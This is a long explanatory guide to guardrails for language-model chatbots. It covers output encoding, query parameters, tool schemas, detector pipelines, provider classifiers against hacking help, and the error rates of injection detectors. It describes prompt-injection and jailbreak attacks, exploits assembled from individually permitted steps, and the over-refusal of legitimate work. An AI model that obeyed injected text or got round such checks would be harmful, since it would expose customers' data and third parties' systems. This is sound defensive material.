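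The list has to include more than her own accounts. If she paid a plumber last month, his account number is in her transactions, and the chatbot may repeat it. She may also type a number and ask whether it is her landlord's. Repeating that number reveals nothing new, but naming its owner would.

A visitor who hasn't logged in has no such list, so the bank's public chatbot should treat every customer account number as forbidden.

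### Why programs should distrust the model

A person who reads a strange line of code in an answer will probably ignore it, but a program may run it. Coralogix, which sells monitoring software, points out that developers can overlook this risk because the model is part of their own application and its output looks like prose.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user. Prompt injection can steer the model's output, so an attacker may be able to choose what the next program receives from it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre compares trusting that output to giving users indirect access to functions they shouldn't control.

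### Web pages

The bank's website should encode each answer before displaying it. Encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning in a web page, so that the browser shows them as text. For example, it replaces `<`, which begins an instruction to the browser, with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as `<`. A script in the answer then appears as text instead of running.

Full encoding also removes bold type, lists and links. If the bank wants to keep these, its software can build the page from a short list of allowed elements and discard everything else. This is safer than listing forbidden elements because browsers can run code in many ways, and the developer would have to think of them all.

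For links, the software should extract the site's name from each address and compare the whole name with the bank's approved sites. Searching the address for the bank's name isn't enough, because `bank.example.refunds.example` contains `bank.example` but belongs to somebody else. The bank must also check that none of its own pages forwards visitors to any address given in the link, because a link to such a page would pass the check but could lead to any site.

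Browsers load images without a click, so the bank can leave images out of answers entirely. As a backup, the website can send a Content Security Policy, which lists the sources the browser may load scripts and images from. If a forbidden image gets past the first check, the browser won't request it. The policy doesn't stop a customer from clicking a link, so it can't replace the check on addresses.

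### Databases

The bank's lookup of transactions uses a query that its own developers wrote:

`SELECT date, amount FROM transactions WHERE account = ? AND date >= ?`

The question marks are parameters. The database receives their values separately from the query, so a value can't change what the query does. The model supplies only the date, and the account number comes from the customer's login. If the model supplies database code instead of a date, the database treats it as an invalid date.

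Parameters can't stand in for table or column names. If customers can sort their transactions, the model should choose either "date" or "amount", and the software should insert the matching column name.

This protection disappears when the model writes the whole query, as it does in some systems that let staff query a database in plain English. OWASP gives the example of a user who asks for a query that deletes every table. Parameters don't help, because deletion is the query's purpose. The database would reject the query if the account running it had read-only access. But a read-only account can still read every customer's balance, so its access should also be limited to the rows and columns that the task requires.

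### Terminals and files

Some programs pass text to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A shell treats certain punctuation as the start of a new command, so inserting the model's text into a command line could let an attacker run commands of their choice. The bank's software can avoid the shell by starting one fixed program and passing it the text as a separate value.

The same approach works for files. If a customer asks for her September statement, the model should choose the month from a list, and the software should find the file. If the model writes the file's location itself, it could point to a different file.

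When engineers read logs in a terminal, some of the invisible control characters described earlier move the cursor or overwrite text, so the screen may show something different from what the log contains. Removing these characters makes the log safe to open but destroys evidence of an attack. Replacing each one with a visible code makes the log safe to open and preserves the evidence.

### Tool calls

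A schema is a machine-readable description of the input a tool accepts. A bank's schema for freezing a card could require two fields: one of the customer's cards and a reason, which must be "lost", "stolen" or "damaged". The software would reject any call with another value or an extra field, such as a new address.

OWASP describes a chatbot whose model passes its response unchecked to an extension that also has administrative functions, causing the extension to shut down for maintenance. Checking the response against a list of allowed values would have prevented the shutdown, provided that shutting down wasn't on the list.

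Tool calls can also disclose data. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) examines agents that pass information to tools run by other companies, and argues that permission to read something doesn't imply permission to send it elsewhere. Its example is a postal address, which is appropriate for arranging a delivery but not for a product-support request. If the bank uses another company's branch finder, the tool needs only a postcode. If the tool also has a free-text "notes" field, the model might add that the customer is getting divorced and wants to open her own account. She wouldn't see that disclosure, because it isn't in her answer.

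### Which checks are guarantees?

Some of these checks settle a question completely, while others estimate the answer:

| Check | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding for a web page | The browser runs none of the text | The text may be false |
| Query with parameters | A value can't change the query | The model may ask for the wrong month |
| Allowed values for a tool | The tool receives only listed values | The model may choose the wrong one |
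| List of permitted account numbers | No other number in the expected format gets through | A number spelled out in words may get through |
| Luhn test | The digits fit together | The card may not exist, or may be anyone's |
| Named-entity recognition | Nothing | It may miss a name or flag an ordinary word |
| Guard model | Nothing | It may misjudge the rule or the answer |

Each guarantee holds only if the code is correct and every copy of the answer passes through it. If a bank's website encodes answers but the bank also emails unencoded transcripts to customers, a script that was harmless on the page could run in the email. The right encoding also depends on the destination, because different characters have special meanings in a web page, a database and a terminal. The software should therefore encode the text just before sending it, when the destination is known.

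Guaranteeing that a call matches its schema does little to ensure that it does what the user intended. The model might freeze a customer's card when she only asked how freezing works, and the call would still match the schema. For actions like this, the bank can ask her to confirm on a screen that its own software produces.

### OneShield, several detectors with one decision

An answer may set off more than one detector, and the right response can depend on the combination. DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OneShield*, describe a system at IBM that separates detection from the decision. It has three kinds of detector:

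- Classifiers assign a text to a category, such as health advice or self-harm.
- Extractors find specific pieces of text, currently 13 types of personal data.
- Comparison detectors look for matches with stored documents, either to find copied confidential text or to check facts.

The detectors run at the same time, each without access to the others' results. A program called the Policy Manager waits for all the results, then lets the text through, blocks it, or masks part of it. It can therefore apply rules that no single detector could. In the paper's example, a policy permits people's names and mildly offensive language, but blocks any sentence that combines a name with detected hate. At the bank, a similar rule could allow a staff member's name in an answer but block a name next to an unknown account number.

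Separating policies from detectors also makes rules easier to change. European and Californian law define personal data differently, and an operator can apply a different policy template in each place while keeping the same detectors.

DeLuca and colleagues give less evidence of accuracy than of design. They say their personal data extractor outperforms open-source ones, but their description of it includes no accuracy figures. They report that their self-harm detector had a precision of 96% on a test set but only 30% to 38% on real contributions to InstructLab, an open-source project for training language models. The detector wrongly flagged fewer than 0.4% of the harmless contributions, but real cases were so rare that most of its alarms were false.

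OneShield also ran as a bot on InstructLab's public website, where it held back suspicious contributions until a team of about ten people had reviewed them. About 100 of the more than 1,200 contributions (8.25%) contained violations that the bot flagged and the team confirmed. The paper doesn't report how many violations the bot missed. The contributions were files of training examples, which can be delayed for review far more easily than answers to a bank customer.

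Because the detectors run in parallel, the delay depends on the slowest one. According to DeLuca and colleagues, that is the personal data extractor, which takes an average of 0.521 milliseconds for a prompt of up to 150 tokens. This figure is surprisingly low, because another detector runs a neural network with 125 million parameters and would have to be even faster. An operator should measure the delay on its own hardware.

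### Blocking, masking, regenerating or handing over

*Blocking* the whole answer is safest when the violation runs through all of it, as it might in a page of investment advice. If the only problem is one wrong phone number, blocking needlessly withholds the rest of a useful explanation.

*Masking* replaces only the offending part of an answer. *ReCoPII* (2026), a study of context-dependent masking, measures two kinds of error. Over-masking hides something that should stay visible, and leakage leaves any character of something that should be hidden. With each person or item counted once, its trained systems over-masked about 1% to 3% and leaked about 3% to 5%. The over-masking rate is uncertain and could be as high as 10%, because the human-checked test contained only 238 mentions that should have stayed visible. On validation data, masking every candidate that one of the detectors found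 still left 1.6% to 8.4% of sensitive mentions at least partly visible in most runs, because the detector had missed all or part of them.

OpenAI's demonstration of Privacy Filter includes an example of over-masking. In an email about a product launch, the filter correctly masks the names and phone number, but it also masks the launch date and labels a project file's reference number as an account number. If the bank's check did the same, it could hide the due date of a customer's loan payment.

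Masking also leaves the rest of the sentence in place. If it hid the name of the Leeds customer in the earlier anecdote, her neighbours could still recognise her.

*Regenerating* means asking the model for another draft. The software should first remove whatever caused the problem, such as a retrieved letter containing a stranger's details. Otherwise, the model may repeat the details in a form the check misses. Each retry also gives a leak another chance to get through. If every draft leaks something and the check catches 90% of leaks, with independent errors, the chance that a leak gets through is 10% with one draft and 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, with up to three. The customer also waits for each attempt, so one retry is usually enough.

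*Handing over* to a member of staff is suitable when a customer needs an answer that the chatbot isn't allowed to give, such as a decision on her refund. It is a poor response to a leaked account number, because a second draft without the number would help her just as much. The engineers who maintain the document collection should still receive an alert.

Masking rarely makes sense for tool calls. A request to send a card to a masked address is useless, so the software should reject the call and tell the model which field was invalid.

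### What a refusal can reveal

A refusal can disclose the fact it was supposed to protect. If someone asks a bank's chatbot about her neighbour and it replies "I can't discuss Mr Reed's overdraft", she learns that he banks there and has an overdraft. The chatbot should give the same reply, in about the same time, whether or not Mr Reed is a customer.

A visible mask has a similar weakness. An attacker who sees "[ACCOUNT_NUMBER]" in an answer learns that the model had an account number in its input, and that rephrasing the question might expose it. A row of asterisks may also reveal how long the hidden text was.

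If the bank blocks only account numbers that appear in its customer table, an attacker could find real accounts by getting the chatbot to write out guessed numbers and seeing which ones it blocks. Checking numbers against a list of the customer's own accounts avoids this, because the software treats every unlisted number the same way, whether or not the account exists.

### One answer through the whole sequence

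A logged-in customer with account 41920635 asks how to dispute a late fee. The search program retrieves the right help page, but also a misfiled complaint letter from another customer. The model drafts this answer:

"You can dispute a late fee by sending us a secure message with the date of the charge. Daniel Reed (account 30718254) had a similar problem and got help from fee-claims.example."

The model also calls the dispute tool to open a case for account 30718254, a number it copied from the letter. The tool's schema has no field for an account number because the software takes that from the login. The software therefore rejects the call, and no case opens in Mr Reed's name.

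The detectors examine the draft at the same time. The pattern detector finds an eight-digit number after the word "account", and the number isn't on the customer's list. It needs no Luhn test because it isn't a card number. Named-entity recognition labels "Daniel Reed" as a person, and the link check finds that fee-claims.example isn't an approved site. The guard model passes the draft because the text is about a fee and makes no promise.

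The policy program receives all four results. It could mask the name and number and remove the link, but the customer would still learn that somebody else had a similar dispute, and the sentence would no longer help her. When a name appears beside an unlisted account number, the bank's rule is to discard the draft, remove the document that contained them, and try once more.

The second draft contains only instructions for sending the secure message. The software runs every check again, encodes the text and displays it. The customer sees an ordinary answer a few seconds late and can't tell that there was a first draft.

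In the log, the software replaces Mr Reed's number with a consistent code and records which checks flagged the draft. It also alerts the team that manages the document collection. Until the team deletes the letter or blocks the search program's access to that folder, the program can retrieve the letter for the next customer who asks about a late fee. The bank would then depend on the output check to catch it again.

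## How do AI companies restrict help with hacking?

The checks described so far protect the bank and its chatbot's users. When someone uses a chatbot to break into another company's network, the victim has no control over that chatbot. A general-purpose assistant also has no narrow domain, so the request isn't off-topic. The model provider therefore sets the restrictions on help with hacking, and they apply to every operator that builds on the model.

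### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Suppose an engineer at a bank gives a model the code of the login page and asks it to find a way past the password check. She wants to fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. A thief with the same code could send the same request, and the same correct answer would help him break in. Help of this kind is called dual-use. A filter that blocks the whole topic of cybersecurity would stop the thief, but it would stop the engineer too. Asking users why they want to know does little to tell them apart, because the thief can give the engineer's reason.

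Blocking both also weakens security, because the flaw stays in the login page and the thief may find it without the model. OpenAI says models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do.

Providers therefore try to judge which side gains more from a particular task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a public model released on 1 September, says that its classifiers block work that requires skills more useful to attackers than to defenders. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the finished programs that run on a computer. The reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the finished program.

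This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it misclassifies some people. Anyone can download the source code of open-source software, so attackers get that help too. The bank's engineer may have only the binary of a program the bank bought from a supplier. Anthropic accepts that some people search binaries for harmless reasons but blocks the searches anyway.

Providers can also allow help with finding flaws but block help with writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to gain access or control. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version of OpenAI's model helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code but not with creating exploits. This restriction still affects some defenders, who write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious or that a repair works.

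### Refusals, classifiers, account reviews and vetted access

Providers combine several safeguards because each one fails in different cases. The first is the model's trained refusals, which need no extra compute at runtime, but a jailbreak can bypass them. Classifiers outside the model's control can block a request or an answer even when the model fails to refuse.

Both layers mostly judge one conversation at a time, and an attacker can spread a job over many. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a user can do something harmful by combining individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. Staff and software therefore also review accounts afterwards and can restrict or close them.

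Vetted access gives defenders help that the public version refuses, once they prove who they are and what they work on. This deals with the dual-use problem more directly than any filter can, because it adds information about the user that the message doesn't contain. It also makes vetted accounts worth stealing, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

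The best-documented classifiers of this kind come from Anthropic, which built them to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules name restricted content, such as how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. They also name permitted content, such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, to limit needless refusals.

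A guard model that reads an operator's policy receives the rules with every message. A Constitutional Classifier learns them beforehand, from examples that other models write:

1. A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category of the constitution, and answers to them.
2. Software produces variations by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks.
3. Another model invents new attacks, and contractors supply harmless questions and answers.
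4. The team trains one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs.

To change a rule, the team edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains.

The output classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token it estimates

*p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ)

where *t*₁ to *t*ₖ are the tokens so far and *y* = 1 means that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. One high estimate is enough to do this, so a brief false alarm ruins a harmless answer. To discourage such alarms, the team gradually changed the training target from the estimate at each token to the highest estimate so far.

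Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The attackers spent more than 3,000 hours by Anthropic's estimate and submitted 113 reports. None got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. A fault in the surrounding software made one report appear to succeed, because it released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

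The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's own chatbot, which made it unusable. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. But the human attackers spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype, so their results don't show how well the practical version would resist human attacks.

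A random tenth of the attackers' messages also gives a rough estimate of what each layer adds. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to them about 16% of the time, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. An input classifier lowered it to 2%, and both classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%.

### The 2026 successor

Separate classifiers for questions and answers can miss harmful answers that look innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This increased the compute needed for the checks by about 50%.

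The team offset the extra compute with a cascade. A classifier that needs little compute reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one that needs more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images, whose first stage quickly rejected most of the candidates.

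In the final version, the cheap stage is a linear probe. A language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. It smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. Only a party that runs the model can use a probe, so a bank that rents its model from a provider cannot.

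The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic to a second classifier. For those exchanges, the system combined the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two tend to make different errors, so they did better together than either did alone.

The table compares four systems. An attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

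| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and easy to believe, but the claim about refusals needs more care. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the previous generation had a rate of only 0.073%, and two of their intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

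The claim that the final version is the most robust rests on attackers finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. They would find one or none about half the time if that version were as weak as the two-stage cascade, and about 12% of the time if it were as weak as the previous generation. The final version is probably at least as good as its predecessors, but the counts are too small to rank it above the cascade.

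Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. They had found none for the cascade either, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. An unclaimed bounty therefore shows that a system is hard to break, but a well-funded attacker may be willing to put in the work.

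### What carries over from chemistry to hacking

Anthropic modelled its cyber safeguards on these classifiers, so the design evidently transfers, but the refusal rates do not, because questions about purifying restricted chemicals are rare, while many people use language models to write and repair software. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic in general. A cyber classifier's borderline questions are about code, so a figure such as 0.05% of all traffic is a poor guide to how often it would interrupt a programmer.

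The argument about universal jailbreaks is also weaker for hacking. Sharma and colleagues have in mind a non-expert who needs correct answers to a long series of questions and can't tell whether an answer is right. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful attacker. If only a detailed answer lets the person continue, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

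Someone writing an exploit can run it to see whether it works, and try again if it doesn't. If each try has a 60% chance of passing a step, three independent tries raise that chance to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and the chance of completing all ten steps to about 52%. Real tries aren't independent, because a classifier that blocks a request once will often block it again. But an attacker who can test each answer still gets more useful help through an imperfect filter than one who can't.

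Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with preset questions, while a cyber attack may involve a model working for hours and making many tool calls. Anthropic says it weighted the training data for its cyber classifiers towards such long tasks. It also tests them with an automated attacker that must achieve a concrete goal, and software checks whether it succeeded. On that test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as its predecessor, Fable 5.

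### One model, two sets of safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It later released a public model, Claude Fable 5, with added classifiers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, these classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another).

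Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's current pair, are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks cyber-related to a trained classifier. The decision to block is based on both the classifier's output and the probe's score. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. Anthropic found that its classifiers intervened consistently across its tests of hacking skill, and concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 already can.

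Because of the fallback, an operator's users may get answers from either of two models. A bank that has tested its guardrails only on Fable 5.1's answers should test them on Opus 4.8's too.

Mythos 5.1 is for vetted people and organisations. When Anthropic published the system card, the vetting programme for cyber security did not yet include the model, and Anthropic directed security professionals to Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Because the product is narrow, it gives defenders much of the model's benefit without letting them, or anyone who steals their password, ask the model for whatever they like.

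Anthropic paid outside firms to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got a working exploit by combining help that Anthropic's policy permits with the output of a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided, but reports no test of this. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan requested 100 harmful and 100 dual-use pieces of information and got useful answers to two requests, both dual-use.

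These results are good, but the tests were short. Bounty hunters took 100 hours to discover the only universal jailbreak they found against the exchange classifier for weapons, which is longer than Trajectory Labs spent in total. Anthropic calls breaking the safeguards extremely difficult, "though not impossible". The four sessions also suggest a limit that better classifiers won't remove, since the policy allows each of the requests made to Fable 5.1.

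### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model at the level the company calls Critical for cyber security. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks on its own, if it has suitable tools and access. OpenAI therefore released it in September with tighter limits than it eventually intends. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The system card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists no change to the cyber safeguards.

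OpenAI emphasizes the model's own refusals more than Anthropic does. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may come from the choice of tests, because OpenAI says attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, leaving those for the classifiers and account reviews to handle.

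Unusually, OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, and it gives its monitoring systems more context about those users. This lets ordinary programmers keep a fairly permissive assistant while people with a record of worrying requests get a stricter one. But if OpenAI wrongly flags a researcher, the model will refuse to answer questions that it answers for everyone else.

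Futurum Group, an analyst firm, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict their most cyber-capable configurations to separate access tiers.

### Legitimate work that gets blocked

Both companies admit that their safeguards stop some honest users. OpenAI says that its checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. It promises to keep adjusting the safeguards and to expand access through Daybreak. Some of the interruptions come from a separate monitor that checks for unauthorised actions by the model. When that monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API that operators use, the task stops, so a bank that builds on Astra needs a message ready for customers whose requests fail for no reason the bank can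 see.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 deliberately blocks some harmless work as a safety margin while the company improves the classifiers. Anthropic tested the models on traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive, and Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Defenders may therefore get more done with a less capable model, and Anthropic recommends this option to vetted security professionals whose work Fable 5.1 blocks.

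Users have complained about the same approach in other fields. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi says the range of biology questions that triggered Fable 5's fallback was sometimes comically broad. Users must also accept 30 days of data retention, so a bank that deletes transcripts sooner would have to change its policy or choose another model. thezvi also says that Anthropic had planned, in a narrow set of cases involving AI development, to alter requests without telling the user. After a strong public reaction, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, and users now always see when the older model takes over.

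Telling users when a weaker model has taken over is especially important in security work. If an engineer asks for a review of a bank's login page and a weaker model silently takes over and reports no flaws, she may stop looking. If she knows about the switch, she can try another tool or apply for vetted access. An attacker who sees the same notice learns that the classifier flagged him, but he could probably have guessed that from the quality of the answer.

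## How often do the controls catch attacks, and how often do they block honest users?

Checks meant to stop attackers can also wrongly flag honest users, sending an engineer's code review to a weaker model or refusing a bank customer's question about her loan. How many honest users are affected depends on a check's error rates and on how rare attacks are.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages a month, and 100 of them are attacks. An input check with 95% recall catches 95. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so its precision is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%. The general formula is:

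precision = *r* × *a* / (*r* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*))

Here *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate, and *a* is the share of messages that are attacks. Reducing *f* makes a large difference:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Even a check that caught all 100 attacks would still have a precision of only 1% if its false positive rate were 1%. If staff spend two minutes on each alarm, they need about 336 hours a month to find the 95 attacks.

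One remedy is to check only where attacks are concentrated, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends. Suppose 50 of the 100 attackers want a replacement card, and only 5,000 messages a month ask for one. Attacks then make up 1% of those messages, and the same check has a precision of about 49%.

Precision also depends on which harmless cases the check is run on. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of the runs were attacks, it raised about 12 false alarms for every true one. Its precision was 12% when the harmless runs were ordinary and 4% when they were hard to tell from attacks.

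### Twenty messages from one customer

False alarms add up over a conversation. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per message, about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰) would contain at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

The errors probably aren't independent, because a customer keeps the same topic and way of writing throughout a conversation. In the extreme case, the check flags every message from 1% of customers and none from anyone else. It then interrupts only 1% of conversations, but those customers can't use the chatbot at all. The false positive rate per message is the same as with independent errors, so the bank should also count how many customers the check affects and how often it stops each one.

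### A slower check on flagged messages

The bank could send the 10,094 flagged messages to a slower, more accurate check. If that check has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on these messages, about 86 attacks and 500 harmless messages remain flagged. Precision rises to about 15%, and staff need about 20 hours to review them instead of 336. The slower check runs on only 1% of the traffic, so most customers never wait for it.

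Using both checks lowers recall. The fast check misses five attacks and the slow check releases nearly ten more, so the pair catches about 86% of attacks instead of 95%. The bank can recover some of the loss by lowering the fast check's threshold. If that raised the fast check's recall to 99% and its false positive rate to 5%, the pair would catch about 89% of attacks, but the slow check would have to process about 50,000 messages.

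These figures are optimistic if both checks tend to misclassify the same messages. The first check has already wrongly flagged every harmless message that reaches the slow check, so the slow check's 5% rate has to be measured on flagged messages, not ordinary traffic.

Some designs send only uncertain cases to the slow check and let the fast one decide the rest. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that three injection detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of the attacks meant to hijack a model's behaviour. Most of the missed attacks scored close to zero, so these designs would have treated them as clearly harmless and not sent them to the slow check.

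The savings from letting traffic skip the slow stage also need to be measured. According to *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the developers of one such design say that over 90% of traffic skips that stage, but they give no measurement. The paper tested a similar design, and only 33% of traffic skipped it.

### Fifteen injection detectors on harmless data

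Chatbots that use tools need checks on the text those tools return, because an attacker may have written some of it. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on such text. The tests came from AgentDojo, whose tasks include banking and travel, and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline.

Liu first ran the correct tool calls for each task with no attacker and no language model, so every result was harmless. Liu then planted attacks, reran the calls, and counted any result that changed as injected. To compare detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless results in each test. The last three columns give recall at that setting. BIPIA is an older public collection of injections in emails, tables and code.

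| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at default setting | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Recall: AgentDojo | Recall: τ-bench | Recall: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
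| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

In one banking task, the user asks an assistant to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns only a confirmation that it has updated the password. PIGuard gave that confirmation the highest possible score, 1.00, so a system that drops flagged results would have failed the task.

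A task involves several tool results, and one false alarm is enough to stop it, so ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the results but would have stopped 69% of the tasks. PIGuard flagged nearly as many results but would have stopped fewer tasks. This suggests that its false alarms more often fell in the same tasks, though with 97 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

An operator choosing a detector by its BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which caught almost no attacks on AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. Horizon-Labs's training data shared nothing with the two agent tests, but it did best on both, probably because it had learned from text in a similar form.

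Horizon-Labs found no false alarms in 339 results, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. Liu treats the recall figures as upper limits because the τ-bench attacks were all in product names and none of the attackers adapted to the detector.

*From Detection to Decision* (2026) evaluated other detectors on a mix of public tests and found worse results. At a 1% false positive rate, the detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks, and the paper concludes that none of them is fit to block messages automatically.

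### Harmless messages that sound like attacks

A customer who writes "Ignore my last message, I've found the charge" uses words that also appear in many injections. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counted false alarms on harmless prompts with one, two or three such trigger words. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. The paper's own guard flagged none, so these false alarms are avoidable.

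Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that a detector with a high F1 can still block many harmless prompts. One of their detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on test data similar to its training data, but blocked about a third of the harmless prompts about security that they took from public collections. They then tried every threshold on three kinds of detector, retraining the two neural networks five times each. No setting had both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on those prompts.

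The usual remedy for false alarms is to add harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data. This almost eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same way as the additions, but many remained on the public prompts. Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the false alarm rate should be much lower in a bank's ordinary traffic. Customers who report a phishing message or ask how a scam works are the most likely to be wrongly flagged, and rule 6 of the bank's policy exists to help them.

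Newer and larger models face the same trade-off between missing attacks and blocking honest users. *SkillHarm* (2026) gave two recent general-purpose models written instructions to watch an AI agent and block harmful actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% and 12% of the successful attacks in two categories, but blocked 42% and 40% of the other runs. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 missed 36% and 44% of the successful attacks, but blocked 26% and 14% of the other runs. The other runs include every run in which no attack succeeded, so some of the blocks may have been justified.

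Editing a sentence in a guard model's instructions may change a bank's error rates more than buying a different guard would. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one language model classified the same 10,054 prompts with four versions of its instructions. The version with the lowest recall caught 11% of indirect injections, with a false positive rate of 1.4%. The version with the highest recall caught 93%, with a false positive rate of 18.9%.

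### Guards tested against real policy documents

A bank has to check for more than injection. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 guards detect violations of domain-specific rules. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains and extracted over 1,000 rules. The finance rules draw on sources such as the US Treasury and FINRA, which oversees American brokers, and cover fraud, insider trading, disinformation and money laundering.

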